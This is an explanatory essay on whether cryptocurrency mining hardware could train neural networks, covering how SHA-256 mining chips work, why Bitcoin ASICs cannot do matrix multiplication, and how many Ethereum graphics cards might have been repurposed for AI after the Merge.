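# Could cryptocurrency mining hardware be used to train neural networks?

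## What is proof-of-work mining, and what does training a neural network need?

Proof-of-work mining is how Bitcoin and some other cryptocurrencies decide who adds the next entry to a shared ledger. Computers compete to solve a puzzle whose answer takes an enormous number of guesses to find and one quick calculation to check, and the winner collects newly issued coins and transaction fees. Training a neural network, the procedure that produces chatbots and most other modern AI systems, also takes very large numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. People who forecast AI have therefore asked how much mining capacity could be used to train neural networks if mining stopped being profitable or an AI developer offered miners more.

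### How mining works

Bitcoin's ledger is a chain of blocks. Each block is a batch of transactions with an 80-byte header. Bitcoin's developer reference, *Block Chain*, lists six fields in that header: a version number, a fingerprint of the previous block's header, a fingerprint of the transactions in this block, the time, an encoded target, and a 32-bit number called the nonce. The nonce has no meaning and is there for miners to change.

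The fingerprints are hashes, the outputs of a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length number that looks random. Bitcoin's function, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit number, and miners apply it twice to the header. Changing a single bit of the header gives a completely different hash, so miners can't work back from the hash they want to the nonce that produces it and have to guess. If the header's hash is at or below the target, the block is valid and the miner broadcasts it. Otherwise, the miner changes the nonce and tries again.

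The developer guide, also titled *Block Chain*, gives the example of a target of 2^255, where half of all possible hashes succeed and a miner needs two attempts on average. Each halving of the target doubles the expected work, so a target of 2^(256−k) takes about 2^k attempts. Nakamoto's design, proposed in the 2008 paper *Bitcoin*, relies on this work being much harder to do than to check. The work grows exponentially with the number of leading zeros the hash must have, while anyone can check a winning header by computing its hash once.

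A 32-bit nonce has only about 4.3 billion possible values. Shirriff (2019), in *Bitcoin mining on an Apollo Guidance Computer*, mentions a USB stick costing under $70 that makes 130 billion attempts per second, so it could try every nonce in about a thirtieth of a second. Once the nonces run out, the miner changes the time field or the block's first transaction, which produces a new header, and tries the nonces again.

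A number called the difficulty measures how hard the puzzle is, and it rises as the target falls. Every 2,016 blocks, the software on each node compares the time those blocks took with an ideal of two weeks, or ten minutes per block. If the blocks came too fast, the difficulty rises in proportion, by at most 300%; if they came too slowly, it falls, by at most 75%. Adding machines to the network therefore speeds up block production only temporarily, because the difficulty then rises and each block becomes harder to win. When machines leave, the difficulty falls, and the remaining miners earn more per machine.

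The hash rate is the number of attempts per second. Observers infer it from the difficulty and the pace at which blocks arrive, because nobody counts the attempts directly. VanEck's *Mid-May 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026) gives a 30-day average of 964 exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is 10^18 attempts. VanEck is an investment firm that discloses its own exposure to bitcoin. At ten minutes per block, that rate comes to nearly 6 × 10^23 attempts, or about 2^79, for each success, and the failed attempts produce nothing usable.

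Mining requires fast hashing but little else. Each attempt uses 80 bytes of input and doesn't depend on any other attempt's result, so a miner needs little memory and only a modest internet connection. In principle, almost any computer can mine. Shirriff got a 1960s Apollo spacecraft computer to do it, at 10.3 seconds per attempt.

### What training needs

A neural network consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called parameters or weights. To use the network, a computer multiplies the input by one table after another, which is called matrix multiplication, with simpler operations in between. In a language model, the input is text, cut into words and pieces of words called tokens, and the output is a prediction of the next token.

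Training repeats three steps for each batch of text. In the forward pass, the computer runs the batch through the network and measures how wrong the predictions are. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers and calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The weight update then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

There is a simple rule for what this costs. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, count one multiplication and one addition per parameter per token in the forward pass, which makes 2 FLOP (floating-point operations). The backward pass takes about twice as many, so the total is about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

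C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The rule leaves out the tables that turn tokens into numbers, along with a cost that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. For the models in that paper the second omission was small. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with scale, has a longer formula with terms for text length and vocabulary, and keeps the factor of 6.

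Kaplan and colleagues' largest models had about 1.5 billion parameters, and their standard schedule was 250,000 updates on batches of 512 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. That is 131 billion tokens, so the rule gives about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power used for AI, estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run it knew of by mid-2026, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 400,000 times as much. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. At that rate, one H100 would need roughly 16,000 years to train Grok 4.

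So developers spread the work over many chips, and memory becomes one of the constraints, along with arithmetic. During training, a chip has to hold its share of the weights, the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them, and usually some running averages for the weight update. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues switched to a different update method for models above a billion parameters because memory ran short. AI chips now commonly carry high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* explains that this memory offers a balance of capacity and speed that cheaper memory lacks.

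The chips also have to exchange data constantly. Each usually handles part of the batch or part of the network, and they must combine their results before the weights can change. Because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, one slow chip in a tightly coupled training run can delay all the others. A miner who loses the connection for a minute loses only that minute's guesses. Hot Chips' *AI Rack Tutorial* (2025) describes the wiring that training needs: very fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink within small groups of chips, a second network joining all the groups in the cluster, and a third connecting the rest of the data centre. The leading systems contain more than 100,000 AI chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

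AI chips differ greatly in speed, so forecasters count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. (For chips without 8-bit arithmetic, it uses 16-bit performance.) Each Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. You and Owen's *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (2024) used 16-bit performance for all chips, so its totals are not strictly comparable with newer ones. The unit measures only peak arithmetic speed, so two fleets with the same total can differ greatly in memory and in the links between chips. For old mining graphics cards, that difference may matter more than the total.

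### The machines that mine

Nakamoto expected ordinary processors to do the mining and described the scheme as "essentially one-CPU-one-vote". But miners moved to graphics cards (GPUs), which can make many attempts in parallel. SHA-256 consists of simple operations on bits that are easy to build directly into a circuit, so manufacturers then produced application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) that compute only Bitcoin's hash. These now do practically all Bitcoin mining, and general-purpose machines cannot compete with them.

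Other coins use other puzzles. Ethereum's suited graphics cards (GPUs), and miners used large numbers of them until 15 September 2022, when the network gave up proof of work in a change called the Merge. Miners still use GPUs for some smaller coins. The developers of Monero, a coin built for privacy, chose a puzzle that favours the ordinary processors in desktops and servers in order to keep specialised chips out.

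These types of hardware differ greatly in their usefulness for AI. A graphics card is programmable, so the same model of card may have been used to mine Ethereum one month and train a small neural network the next. An ordinary processor can also train a network, but slowly. Bitcoin's ASICs cannot run AI, according to Wu (2026) in *Where AI meets blockchain*, an analysis from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Bitcoin has by far the biggest mining industry, so most of what people think of as "mining hardware" is Bitcoin ASICs.

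### Where the question comes from

In May 2013, Quartz's *The bitcoin network is now more powerful than the top 500 supercomputers* put the network at eight times the combined power of those machines. Siluk (2013), in *Bitcoin network out-muscles top 500 supercomputers*, reported the same claim but noted that mining involves no floating-point arithmetic. The figure of just over 10^18 FLOP per second came from multiplying the hash rate by about 12,700 FLOP per hash, a conversion from 2011. According to the Kurzweil Library's *Bitcoin network speed 8 times faster than top 500 supercomputers combined* (2013), the conversion estimated how much floating-point work miners' graphics cards could have done instead. That estimate made sense while miners used graphics cards, but became meaningless once they switched to ASICs.

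People still compare Bitcoin's hash rate with the power of supercomputers, although the basis for the comparison no longer holds. In June 2026, Peker's *Bitcoin hash rate now 600000 times greater than top supercomputers* repeated the comparison, this time against the top 100 machines.

It also reached LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who try to forecast AI. In a discussion there around 2018, one participant put the Bitcoin network at 10^23 FLOP per second, 60 times all other computers combined. Another was puzzled, since this would mean that more than 98% of the world's computing capacity was mining bitcoin. A user named eventuallyalways replied that the figure was misleading because miners use specialised hardware, and that if every other computer in the world started mining, the hash rate might go up by a couple of per cent. Such figures seem best read as a measure of how bad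 general-purpose computers are at Bitcoin's puzzle, not of how good mining chips would be at anything else.

In a separate LessWrong discussion, the original poster wondered whether a very large cryptocurrency boom might delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, by drawing investment away from productive work. One commenter replied that mining more likely speeds AI up, since miners' purchases help pay for better GPUs and new chip factories. This claim is about mining's effect on future chip production, and it could be true even if no mining machine ever trained a network.

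### What "idle" can mean

Forecasters use the term "hardware overhang" for computing capacity that AI developers do not yet use but could take up quickly. Idle mining machines might qualify, but people call mining capacity idle in at least three different situations.

One is that the owner has switched the machine off because its electricity costs more than the coins it earns. Yellow's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Falls 7.76%* (2026) attributed a large drop in difficulty that March to this. Such shutdowns tend to reverse, because lower difficulty raises the earnings of every remaining machine and brings some of the others back. Owners are also slow to switch machines off. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Hashrate Slides 14% From October Peak* (2026) noted in January that the price of bitcoin had fallen by nearly 30% and the hash rate by only about half as much.

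A machine may also be available but not in use. Wu gives the example of io.net, a marketplace that rents out other people's computing devices. It lists 327,000 registered devices, but only about 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. The larger figure includes old registrations and fake ones from 2024, so it is a poor measure of how much hardware is available but idle.

In the third situation, the capacity is busy mining, and a buyer has to pay more than mining does to get it. This is already happening with electricity. An industry figure told CoinDesk (2024) that other kinds of computing were starting to push miners out of the competition for cheap power. In the same article Jaran Mellerud, a co-founder of the mining firm Hashlabs, suggested that miners might move to countries with fewer AI data centres. If he is right, AI companies will take over the power supply, but the ASICs will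 keep mining elsewhere.

Idleness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an overhang. Switched-off Bitcoin ASICs add nothing to AI computing, while a busy mining site with a good grid connection may add a lot once someone installs AI chips there.

For this reason chips, sites and factory capacity need separate answers. The answer for chips depends on what their circuits can compute, which the manufacturer fixed when it made them. The answer for sites depends on the cost and time of conversion. Wu observes that miners are selling what surrounds their machines, including grid connections that now take three to five years to obtain. Factory capacity matters only for chips that have not been made yet. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) says that a single company in Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips, so a production slot used there for a mining chip is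 unavailable for an AI chip. A fall in mining orders could free such slots, but it would not make existing ASICs any more useful.

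## Why can a Bitcoin mining chip not train a neural network?

Wu is right that Bitcoin's chips cannot run AI. Their circuits can compute only SHA-256, so they cannot train a neural network even very slowly.

### SHA-256 step by step

SHA-256 works on 32-bit words, which one can think of as whole numbers from 0 to about 4.3 billion. The official definition comes from NIST, the US standards agency, and uses only a handful of operations:

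- Rotation moves the bits of a word to the right, and the bits that fall off the end come back in on the left. A shift does the same but drops them.
- XOR compares two words bit by bit and gives 1 wherever the bits differ.
- The choice function, Ch(x, y, z), uses each bit of x as a switch. Where x has a 1, the result takes its bit from y, and where x has a 0, from z.
- The majority function, Maj(x, y, z), gives whichever bit at least two of the three words have in that position.
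- Addition modulo 2^32 is ordinary addition that throws away whatever no longer fits into 32 bits, like a car's mileage counter rolling over.

The function reads its message in chunks of 64 bytes, or sixteen words. It stretches each chunk into a message schedule of 64 words, W(0) to W(63). The first sixteen are the chunk itself, and each later word mixes four earlier ones:

W(t) = σ1(W(t−2)) + W(t−7) + σ0(W(t−15)) + W(t−16)

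Here σ0 and σ1 each take one word, make two rotated copies and one shifted copy of it, and XOR the three together.

Then come 64 rounds of scrambling. The function keeps eight working words, called a to h, and in round t it computes two temporary values:

T1 = h + Σ1(e) + Ch(e, f, g) + K(t) + W(t)

T2 = Σ0(a) + Maj(a, b, c)

Σ0 and Σ1 each XOR three rotated copies of one word. K(t) is a constant that differs for every round and is derived from the cube roots of the first 64 primes. The new a is T1 + T2, the new e is d + T1, and the other six words move along one place. After the last round, the function adds the eight words to the values they had before the first round. One compression consists of the schedule, the rounds and these final additions.

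None of the arithmetic in Bitcoin mining is difficult. Shirriff, who wrote *Bitcoin mining on an Apollo Guidance Computer*, also did it with pencil and paper, at a rate of 0.67 hashes a day.

One compression takes 600 additions, counted from the definition. In each round, T1 takes four, T2 takes one, and the new a and e take one each, which makes seven per round and 448 over 64 rounds. The schedule has 48 computed words with three additions each, which adds 144. The remaining eight come at the end.

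### Two compressions per attempt

Bitcoin's 80-byte header is too long for one chunk, so the function pads it to fill two. The first hash therefore takes two compressions, and the second hash takes one more.

Miners don't repeat all three compressions for every attempt, though. *AsicBoost* (Hanke, 2016) shows that the nonce and three other short pieces of the header fall into the second chunk. Changing the nonce doesn't change the first chunk, so the miner compresses that chunk once and reuses the eight-word result (the "mid state") for all 4.3 billion nonces. That leaves two compressions per attempt, or 1,200 additions.

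Real chips do somewhat less work than this. *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* (2013) describes the available shortcuts. The nonce only enters in the fourth round of its compression, so the first three rounds are the same for every nonce. The words that must be zero are nearly finished three rounds before the end, so the chip can usually reject the attempt there. One more round reduces to adding 1 to two numbers each time the nonce goes up by 1. Together, these shortcuts remove seven of the 128 rounds and reduce the work to about 1.89 compressions, or some 1,130 additions.

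Chip designers also use carry-save adders, which sum several numbers at once and put off the carrying until the end. With these, a round needs two full adders instead of seven. So 1,200 is the number of additions in the definition, and a chip may have far fewer full adders. The count is good enough for the rough comparisons below.

### What matrix multiplication needs

To multiply two n × n tables of numbers, a computer takes each row of the first and each column of the second, multiplies them number by number and adds up the products. There are n² results, and each needs n multiplications and about n additions, so the total is about 2n³ operations. The two inputs and the result contain only 3n² numbers. Each input number is used in n multiplications.

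Take n = 4,096, a plausible size for a layer in a language model. The multiplication takes about 1.4 × 10^11 operations on 50 million numbers. At 2 bytes a number, that is about 101 megabytes, so the computer does

2n³ / (2 × 3n²) = n/3 ≈ 1,365 operations per byte.

The chip can achieve that ratio only if each number travels between it and its main memory once. If it fetched both inputs again for every multiplication, it would get two operations (a multiplication and an addition) out of every 4 bytes, and an H100 running at 10^15 FLOP/s would need 2,000 terabytes of data per second. With perfect reuse it needs about 0.7 terabytes per second, which high-bandwidth memory can supply. Fast multipliers are therefore of little use without memory on the chip to hold the numbers that will be reused.

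A hundred megabytes is a lot to keep next to the multipliers, so chips work on square tiles of the tables. A chip that loads a b × b tile from each input and keeps the running totals in its own memory does b/2 operations per byte loaded. With b = 1,024, that is 512 operations per byte, and the three tiles take up about 6 megabytes. Larger tiles reduce traffic to main memory but need more memory on the chip.

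Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running neural networks, devotes much of its area to memory. According to Xie, Davidson and colleagues in *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing*, a 24-megabyte buffer for temporary data takes up a third of the chip, while the matrix multiplication unit takes up a quarter. The multipliers sit in a grid and pass numbers to their neighbours, so one fetch from the buffer serves many multiplications. Google put additional memory chips on the same card, and the next two versions of the TPU had 16 and then 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory.

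A chip used for training must also follow instructions that specify which numbers to fetch, what to do with them and where to put the results. These steps vary because layers differ in size, other operations come between the multiplications, and the backward pass uses the same weights as the forward pass but in a different arrangement. On the TPU, a host computer sends the instructions.

Mining needs very little incoming data. Hanke describes the work item sent to a mining chip as the 32-byte mid state and 12 bytes from the second chunk. The chip produces the nonces itself, so it can make 4.3 billion attempts from those 44 bytes. These attempts take about 5 × 10^12 additions, or more than 10^11 per byte received, which is some 80 million times the figure for the matrix example. A chip that receives so little data doesn't need a large memory.

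AsicBoost is the one known way to reuse data in mining. If several headers differ only in their first chunk, they can share the message schedule of the second. Hanke, one of AsicBoost's inventors, puts the saving at 12.5% when two headers share a schedule and 20% when five do. The saving can never exceed about a quarter, whereas reuse in matrix multiplication cuts memory traffic by a factor of thousands.

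### What is on a mining chip

The programmable chips that some miners used from 2011, called FPGAs, already had the typical design. Xie and colleagues describe it as a kind of assembly line with separate circuits for each of the 64 rounds. A nonce enters at one end and moves along one round with every tick of the clock, with others right behind it, so the line completes one attempt per tick. The first mining ASICs followed these designs loosely. One early chip from the manufacturer Butterfly Labs had 16 such lines, each computing the full double hash. (Hanke notes that some chips instead have one set of circuits go through the rounds repeatedly, which takes up less space.)

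When each round has its own circuits, a rotation needs no logic gates, because the designer connects each wire to a different position in the next round. The constants are also built into the wiring. This makes the chips very efficient, but also useless for anything else. A programmer can replace a GPU's "rotate by 7" instruction with a different one, but can't change the metal connections that perform the rotation on an ASIC like this.

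Intel's Bonanza Mine is a more recent example of a mining chip. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Details Its Bitcoin-Mining 'Bonanza Mine' Chips and 3,600-Watt Miner* reports that 258 engines, all computing double SHA-256, fill 90% of a chip measuring 4.14 by 3.42 millimetres. That leaves about 1.4 square millimetres for everything else. A complete mining machine contains 300 of these chips. The innovations Intel listed for a 2022 engineering conference include a hashing circuit optimised for Bitcoin and message-schedule circuits that run at half the clock speed to save power. Both make sense only in a chip used solely for mining.

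Xie and colleagues also summarise a study of server designs specialised for several tasks, including Bitcoin mining and convolutional neural networks, which are often used for images. The Bitcoin design needed no communication between chips and little or no on-chip memory, whereas the neural network design had memory built into each chip and fast links between chips. Each design was far more efficient than GPUs at its own task.

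But memory alone would not make a mining chip useful for AI. Litecoin, another proof-of-work coin, has a puzzle that requires a lot of memory. The study's Litecoin chip design was full of on-chip memory, but its circuits would still compute only Litecoin's hash.

### Converting hashes into operations

At a hash rate of 941 EH/s, close to the VanEck average from May 2026, and 1,200 additions per attempt, the Bitcoin network performs about 1.1 × 10^24 additions per second. 15.7 million H100s, which is in the range of estimates for the world's AI chips, would perform 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s at a nominal 10^15 each. If each addition counts as one FLOP, the Bitcoin network looks about 70 times larger.

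The factor depends heavily on how one counts operations. It would be about 760 with the conversion behind the 2013 headlines, which was about 12,700 FLOP per hash. Counting XORs and rotations as well as additions would give a different factor again.

None of these 10^24 additions could go towards training, because the chips don't let anyone choose which numbers to add. AI developers would be very interested in a machine that could perform 10^24 additions per second on numbers of their choice. The main obstacle is not that mining uses whole numbers while most training uses floating-point numbers, though people often give this explanation. Google's first TPU ran neural networks on 8-bit and 16-bit whole numbers. Mining chips also lack multipliers, but this isn't decisive on its own, since a computer can build a multiplication out of shifts and additions.

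A user cannot give a mining chip two numbers and get their sum back. In every round, the chip's adders receive the results of the previous round, a word from the message schedule and a constant. Their output goes straight into the next round and cannot be read from outside the chip. The conversion therefore counts additions that the chip does perform, but the total has no bearing on AI.

### Could someone trick the chip into it?

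One objection is that a mining chip might be able to emulate a general-purpose computer, though very inefficiently, because SHA-256 contains the necessary logic. Its Ch function can compute both AND and NOT, since Ch(x, y, 0) is the same as "x AND y" and Ch(x, 0, 1) is the same as "NOT x". These two operations are enough to build any digital circuit, including a multiplier or a whole GPU.

AND and NOT gates can be connected to form any circuit, but on a mining ASIC the manufacturer has already connected them. The owner can choose the 44 bytes of the work item, which needn't come from a real block header because the hashing circuits work the same way on any midstate. The remaining steps are fixed. The chip performs two compressions and checks the result, then returns a nonce if the hash passes and nothing if it fails.

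Using the chip to compute even a single AND would require work items for which a passing nonce exists exactly when two chosen bits are both 1. SHA-256 scrambles its input so thoroughly that the only known way to find such work items is to compute hashes until some turn up. Preparing a single AND this way would take billions of operations, while an ordinary processor can compute it in one operation.

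Mining chips also output too little data. Suppose every chip in the network reported each nonce whose hash starts with 32 zero bits, which is a far easier test than winning a block. About one attempt in 4.3 billion would pass. At 941 EH/s, that is 2.2 × 10^11 nonces per second, or about 0.9 terabytes per second for the whole Bitcoin network at 4 bytes per nonce. A single H100 needs nearly that much data from its memory in the 4,096 × 4,096 example, even with perfect reuse. The network's output would also be effectively random numbers.

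Owners can reprogram part of a mining machine, but not its hashing chips. In the general design that Xie and colleagues describe, the programmable part is a control processor or an FPGA that sends work to the ASICs. This controller might even run a small neural network by itself, but the hashing chips would contribute nothing. Owners of FPGA miners could load a completely new circuit design, but ASICs soon replaced those machines in Bitcoin mining.

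### Networks with one-bit weights

A better objection comes from research on neural networks in which every weight and input is either +1 or −1. Each value can be stored as a single bit, and multiplying two of them becomes an XOR. SHA-256 uses many XORs, and it also has a majority function, which is a natural way to combine several +1s and −1s into one.

Camacho and Camacho tried to build such a network as a student project at MIT, described in *Single Bit Neural Nets Did Not Work*. Their basic unit took three inputs and three weights, XORed each input with its weight, and output the majority of the three results. They wanted to use single bits for everything in training, including the gradients, which determine which way each weight changes. The backward pass had the same form as the forward pass, so both could share circuits. They built the design on an FPGA.

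The network learned to produce a fixed output from a fixed input, but on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, it did no better than random guessing, even after several design changes. One failed student project doesn't show that one-bit training is impossible, and other researchers have trained networks with very low-precision weights while keeping higher-precision gradients.

A mining chip has only one part of the two students' processor, the XOR logic, which took little time to run. The processor also needed registers for inputs, weights and gradients; memories for data, weights and intermediate results; and instructions to load and save them. Reading and writing memory was by far its slowest operation, at about 60 clock cycles. Transferring one example from outside took even longer, about a millisecond, while running it through the network took about a microsecond.

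Even that logic is arranged wrongly for a neural network. A one-bit network has to XOR an input with a separately chosen weight. In SHA-256, the XORs in the Σ and σ functions combine rotated copies of the same word, and the majority function works on a, b and c, where b and c are the values a had one and two rounds earlier, so there is nowhere to put a weight. A network of practical size must also add up far more than three products for each output and then use the sum, but a mining chip's sums go straight into the next round and can't be used for anything else.

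When the network failed, Camacho and Camacho tried to turn their processor into a Bitcoin miner by replacing the neural network circuits with circuits for SHA-256's schedule and compression. They ran out of time before it produced correct hashes. They could attempt the switch because the processor was on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits its owner can reconfigure.

### Is Bitcoin mining secretly training an AI?

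The same facts are evidence against some people's suspicion that all this computation has a hidden purpose and that Bitcoin miners are unknowingly training an AI. Training needs a supply of data, a place to keep the weights and a way to get the updates back out. A mining chip receives 44 bytes for up to 4.3 billion attempts, stores no weights and reports a few nonces.

The network adds about 144 blocks a day to the public ledger, and their headers total less than 12 kilobytes, so the ledger is not a hidden channel for results either. The code for the basic mining loop is also public and only a few lines long.

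If manufacturers hid AI circuits among the hashing circuits, those circuits would take up extra space and power. On Intel's chip, they would have had to share the 1.4 square millimetres with everything else that isn't a hashing engine. The AI circuits would also need far more data than miners send to their machines, and downloading training data at the required rate would be easy to notice on the owner's internet connection. It's hard to prove that no chip contains anything unexpected, but a secret training run would require almost every part of a mining operation to be different from what people can observe.

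Nor could the hashes themselves serve as training material, since random-looking numbers give a network nothing to learn.

None of this applies to a coin whose puzzle is matrix multiplication. Miners would need different chips for it, and whether their results could be useful for AI is a separate question.

### How badly GPUs mine Bitcoin

Hardware suited to training neural networks is also poorly suited to mining Bitcoin. Xie and colleagues compare ordinary processors, a graphics card and their own design for an ASIC server at mining Bitcoin. A gigahash (GH) is a billion attempts.

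| Hardware | Attempts per second | Power | Power per GH/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Intel Core i7 processors | 0.13 GH/s | 310 W | 2,385 W |
| AMD 7970 graphics card | 0.68 GH/s | 285 W | 419 W |
| ASIC server (design study) | 7,341 GH/s | 3,731 W | 0.51 W |

The graphics card needs about 800 times as much power as the ASIC server for the same number of attempts. Matching 941 EH/s with such cards would take about 1.4 trillion of them and nearly 400 terawatts, many times what all the world's power stations produce. The card and the ASICs in this comparison both have 28-nanometre circuits, so better manufacturing doesn't explain the gap. An early USB mining stick used a much older 130-nanometre process and was still 40 times as energy-efficient as the card.

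Modern AI chips are much faster than the AMD 7970, an old gaming card, but even an H100 could not exceed about 830 GH/s. That limit assumes that it uses its full 10^15 operations per second for SHA-256's additions, at 1,200 additions per attempt, and that the rotations and XORs take no time. Six or seven of the cheap USB sticks that Shirriff mentioned would match that rate.

The true figure must be far lower, because 10^15 is the speed of the H100's matrix multiplication circuits. Those circuits can't rotate 32-bit words, so the slower general-purpose part of the chip would have to do the hashing. Even at 830 GH/s each, a rate they couldn't reach, all 15.7 million H100s together would add only about 13 EH/s, or 1.4% of Bitcoin's hash rate.

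## How useful were Ethereum's graphics cards for AI after mining ended?

Unlike ASICs, graphics cards can be programmed for other work. On 15 September 2022, the Merge ended Ethereum mining, which had been the main use of millions of cards. OpenAI released ChatGPT eleven weeks later, and demand for AI computing rose sharply. This was an excellent opportunity to move mining hardware into AI, but only a small part of it seems to have been moved.

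The Merge was an imperfect experiment because miners had years of warning, though many didn't believe it. Locke (2022), in *Some Ethereum leaders are worried people are investing in crypto mining equipment*, reported that the developers had promised the change for five years and kept delaying it. One of them, Tim Beiko, worried that April about newcomers paying $3,000 for a machine that would stop working three months later. Cryptocurrency prices also fell during 2022, so miners had less money for conversions than they would have had a year earlier.

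### A puzzle limited by memory

Ethereum's developers designed its hash function, Ethash, so that mining would depend more on fast memory than on fast arithmetic. A miner first generates a table of random-looking data, which had grown to more than 5 gigabytes by the time mining ended. For each attempt, the miner hashes the block header with a nonce and uses the result to pick a 128-byte piece of the table. The miner then mixes that piece into the result, which determines the next piece. After 64 pieces, the miner computes a final hash and checks whether it meets the target.

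The miner can't know which piece comes next, so it has to keep the whole table in fast memory. Checking an answer is much easier, because the checker can recompute the 64 pieces from a far smaller table.

Each attempt therefore reads 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes. *Green NFTs* (2022), a study of the emissions from Ethereum mining, gives a rate of 27.31 million attempts per second (MH/s) for AMD's RX 590, a modest card from 2018. At that rate, the card reads 224 gigabytes per second, nearly 90% of its memory's maximum. So an Ethereum card's hash rate is a good measure of its memory speed, but a poor one of how fast it can multiply.

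Graphics cards have the fast memory that Ethash needs because drawing images needs it too. A company that built an Ethash ASIC had to buy similar memory chips, which limited the ASIC's advantage. In *Ethereum Emissions*, a study of the network's electricity use, McDonald (2021) found that a miner with over 300 Innosilicon A10 ASICs got a median of 374 MH/s per machine. This is less than four times the rate of the fastest graphics cards, a far smaller advantage than Bitcoin's ASICs have.

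### What a mining rig lacked

Most of Ethereum's hash rate came from purpose-built rigs. McDonald looked at about 70,000 active machines in one mining pool. Those with a hash rate below 100 MH/s, probably single cards, made up 31% of the machines but only 3% of the hash rate. Machines above 350 MH/s supplied 74% of the hash rate, and a typical one seems to have had about six cards.

A mining rig can train a small network, but for anything larger, memory on the cards is the first obstacle. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. Common mining cards such as Nvidia's RTX 3070 and AMD's RX 580 have 8 gigabytes, enough for at most 500 million parameters. The practical limit is lower because the intermediate results of the forward pass also take up memory. In 2020, Kaplan and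 colleagues were training models with 1.5 billion parameters. By comparison, Nvidia's H100 AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory.

Cards that train a model together also have to exchange data, and mining rigs are bad at this. Builders usually connected each card to the motherboard with a cheap riser cable that had a single data lane, while a gaming PC has sixteen. This didn't slow mining, because each card read from a table in its own memory.

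Suppose six RTX 3070s train a 400-million-parameter model together, and each processes 8,192 tokens before they combine their gradients. By the 6 × N × D rule, each card performs about 2 × 10^13 operations, which takes a quarter of a second at peak speed. The gradients total 0.8 gigabytes, and each card must send about 1.3 gigabytes to combine them with the others. A single PCIe lane carries at most about 1 gigabyte per second on the hardware of the time, so the cards would spend roughly five times as long communicating as calculating. They could communicate less often by processing more tokens per update, but very large batches make training less efficient.

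The rest of the rig was also minimal. McDonald estimates that a dedicated rig might use as little as 20 watts for everything except the cards, compared with about 650 watts for six cards. A training machine needs a decent processor and plenty of storage to prepare the data and feed it to the cards. It also needs an internet connection that can handle large downloads, and combining rigs in different places for one training run would require a much better connection.

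A reader called bit_user made much the same assessment in a comment on Tom's Hardware's *Miner Pivots 38,000 GPUs From Crypto to AI*. The commenter thought mining rigs were fine for running simple models, for example on compressed video, but "absolutely horrible" for large language models and for training in general, because the rigs lacked main memory and fast links between GPUs.

An owner can fix most of this by moving the cards into better servers, but that costs money and doesn't add memory to the cards.

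### How many cards were there?

Nobody counted Ethereum's cards, but the network's hash rate allows a rough estimate of how many there were. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) reports a hash rate of 873.93 terahashes per second (TH/s, or trillions of attempts per second) on 7 September 2022, eight days before the Merge.

Two figures from McDonald's study give a hash rate per card. Typical hardware at the time of the Merge made 0.48 MH/s per watt, and the median card in user benchmarks drew 109 watts. Multiplying them gives about 52 MH/s per card, and

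873.93 TH/s ÷ 52 MH/s ≈ 17 million cards.

The true number could be quite different. The network would have needed fewer than 9 million cards if all of them had been among the fastest, at about 100 MH/s, and 32 million if all had been RX 590s. McDonald's checks on machines in use in late 2021 gave lower efficiencies of 0.34 to 0.38 MH/s per watt, which would mean 21 to 24 million cards at the same power. But the mix of cards was becoming more efficient, and large mining companies had better cards than most. An unknown share of the hash rate also came from ASICs, which reduces the number of graphics cards needed to account for the rest.

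Miners' spending gives another check on the figure of 17 million cards. Bitpro Consulting, a brokerage for miners, estimated that miners had spent $15 billion on these processors, according to Bloomberg's *AI Needs Specialized Processors. Crypto Miners Say They Have Them* (2023). That is about $900 per card. *Green NFTs* used a price of $650 for the RX 590 during the 2021 shortage, and newer cards cost more, so 17 million seems right to within a factor of two.

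### From cards to H100-equivalents

A card's contribution to AI depends on its arithmetic speed, which varies between models far more than hash rate does. The table shows what 873.93 TH/s would amount to if every card had been the same model. The arithmetic speeds are the manufacturers' peak figures for 16-bit numbers, in trillions of operations per second, with an H100 counted as 1,000.

| Card | Hash rate per card | Cards needed | 16-bit speed per card | H100-equivalents |
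|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 590 | 27 MH/s | 32 million | 7 | 230,000 |
| Nvidia RTX 3070 | 60 MH/s | 15 million | 81 | 1.2 million |
| Nvidia RTX 3090 | 100 MH/s | 9 million | 142 | 1.2 million |

1.2 million H100-equivalents is a reasonable upper bound. A network made up only of Nvidia's RTX 20 series would be somewhat above this, because those cards mined slowly relative to their arithmetic speed, but the real network had a very different mix of cards. The RX 590 does so badly because it lacks the matrix multiplication circuits in Nvidia's RTX cards.

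The figure is lower for the actual mix of cards. McDonald cites statistics from HiveOS, a program for managing mining rigs, which show that 45% of the GPUs in November 2021 were AMD cards. If those performed like the RX 590 and all the Nvidia cards like the RTX 3070, 17 million cards would come to about 800,000 H100-equivalents. Some of AMD's newer cards were faster than the RX 590, but many of the Nvidia cards were older models without matrix circuits.

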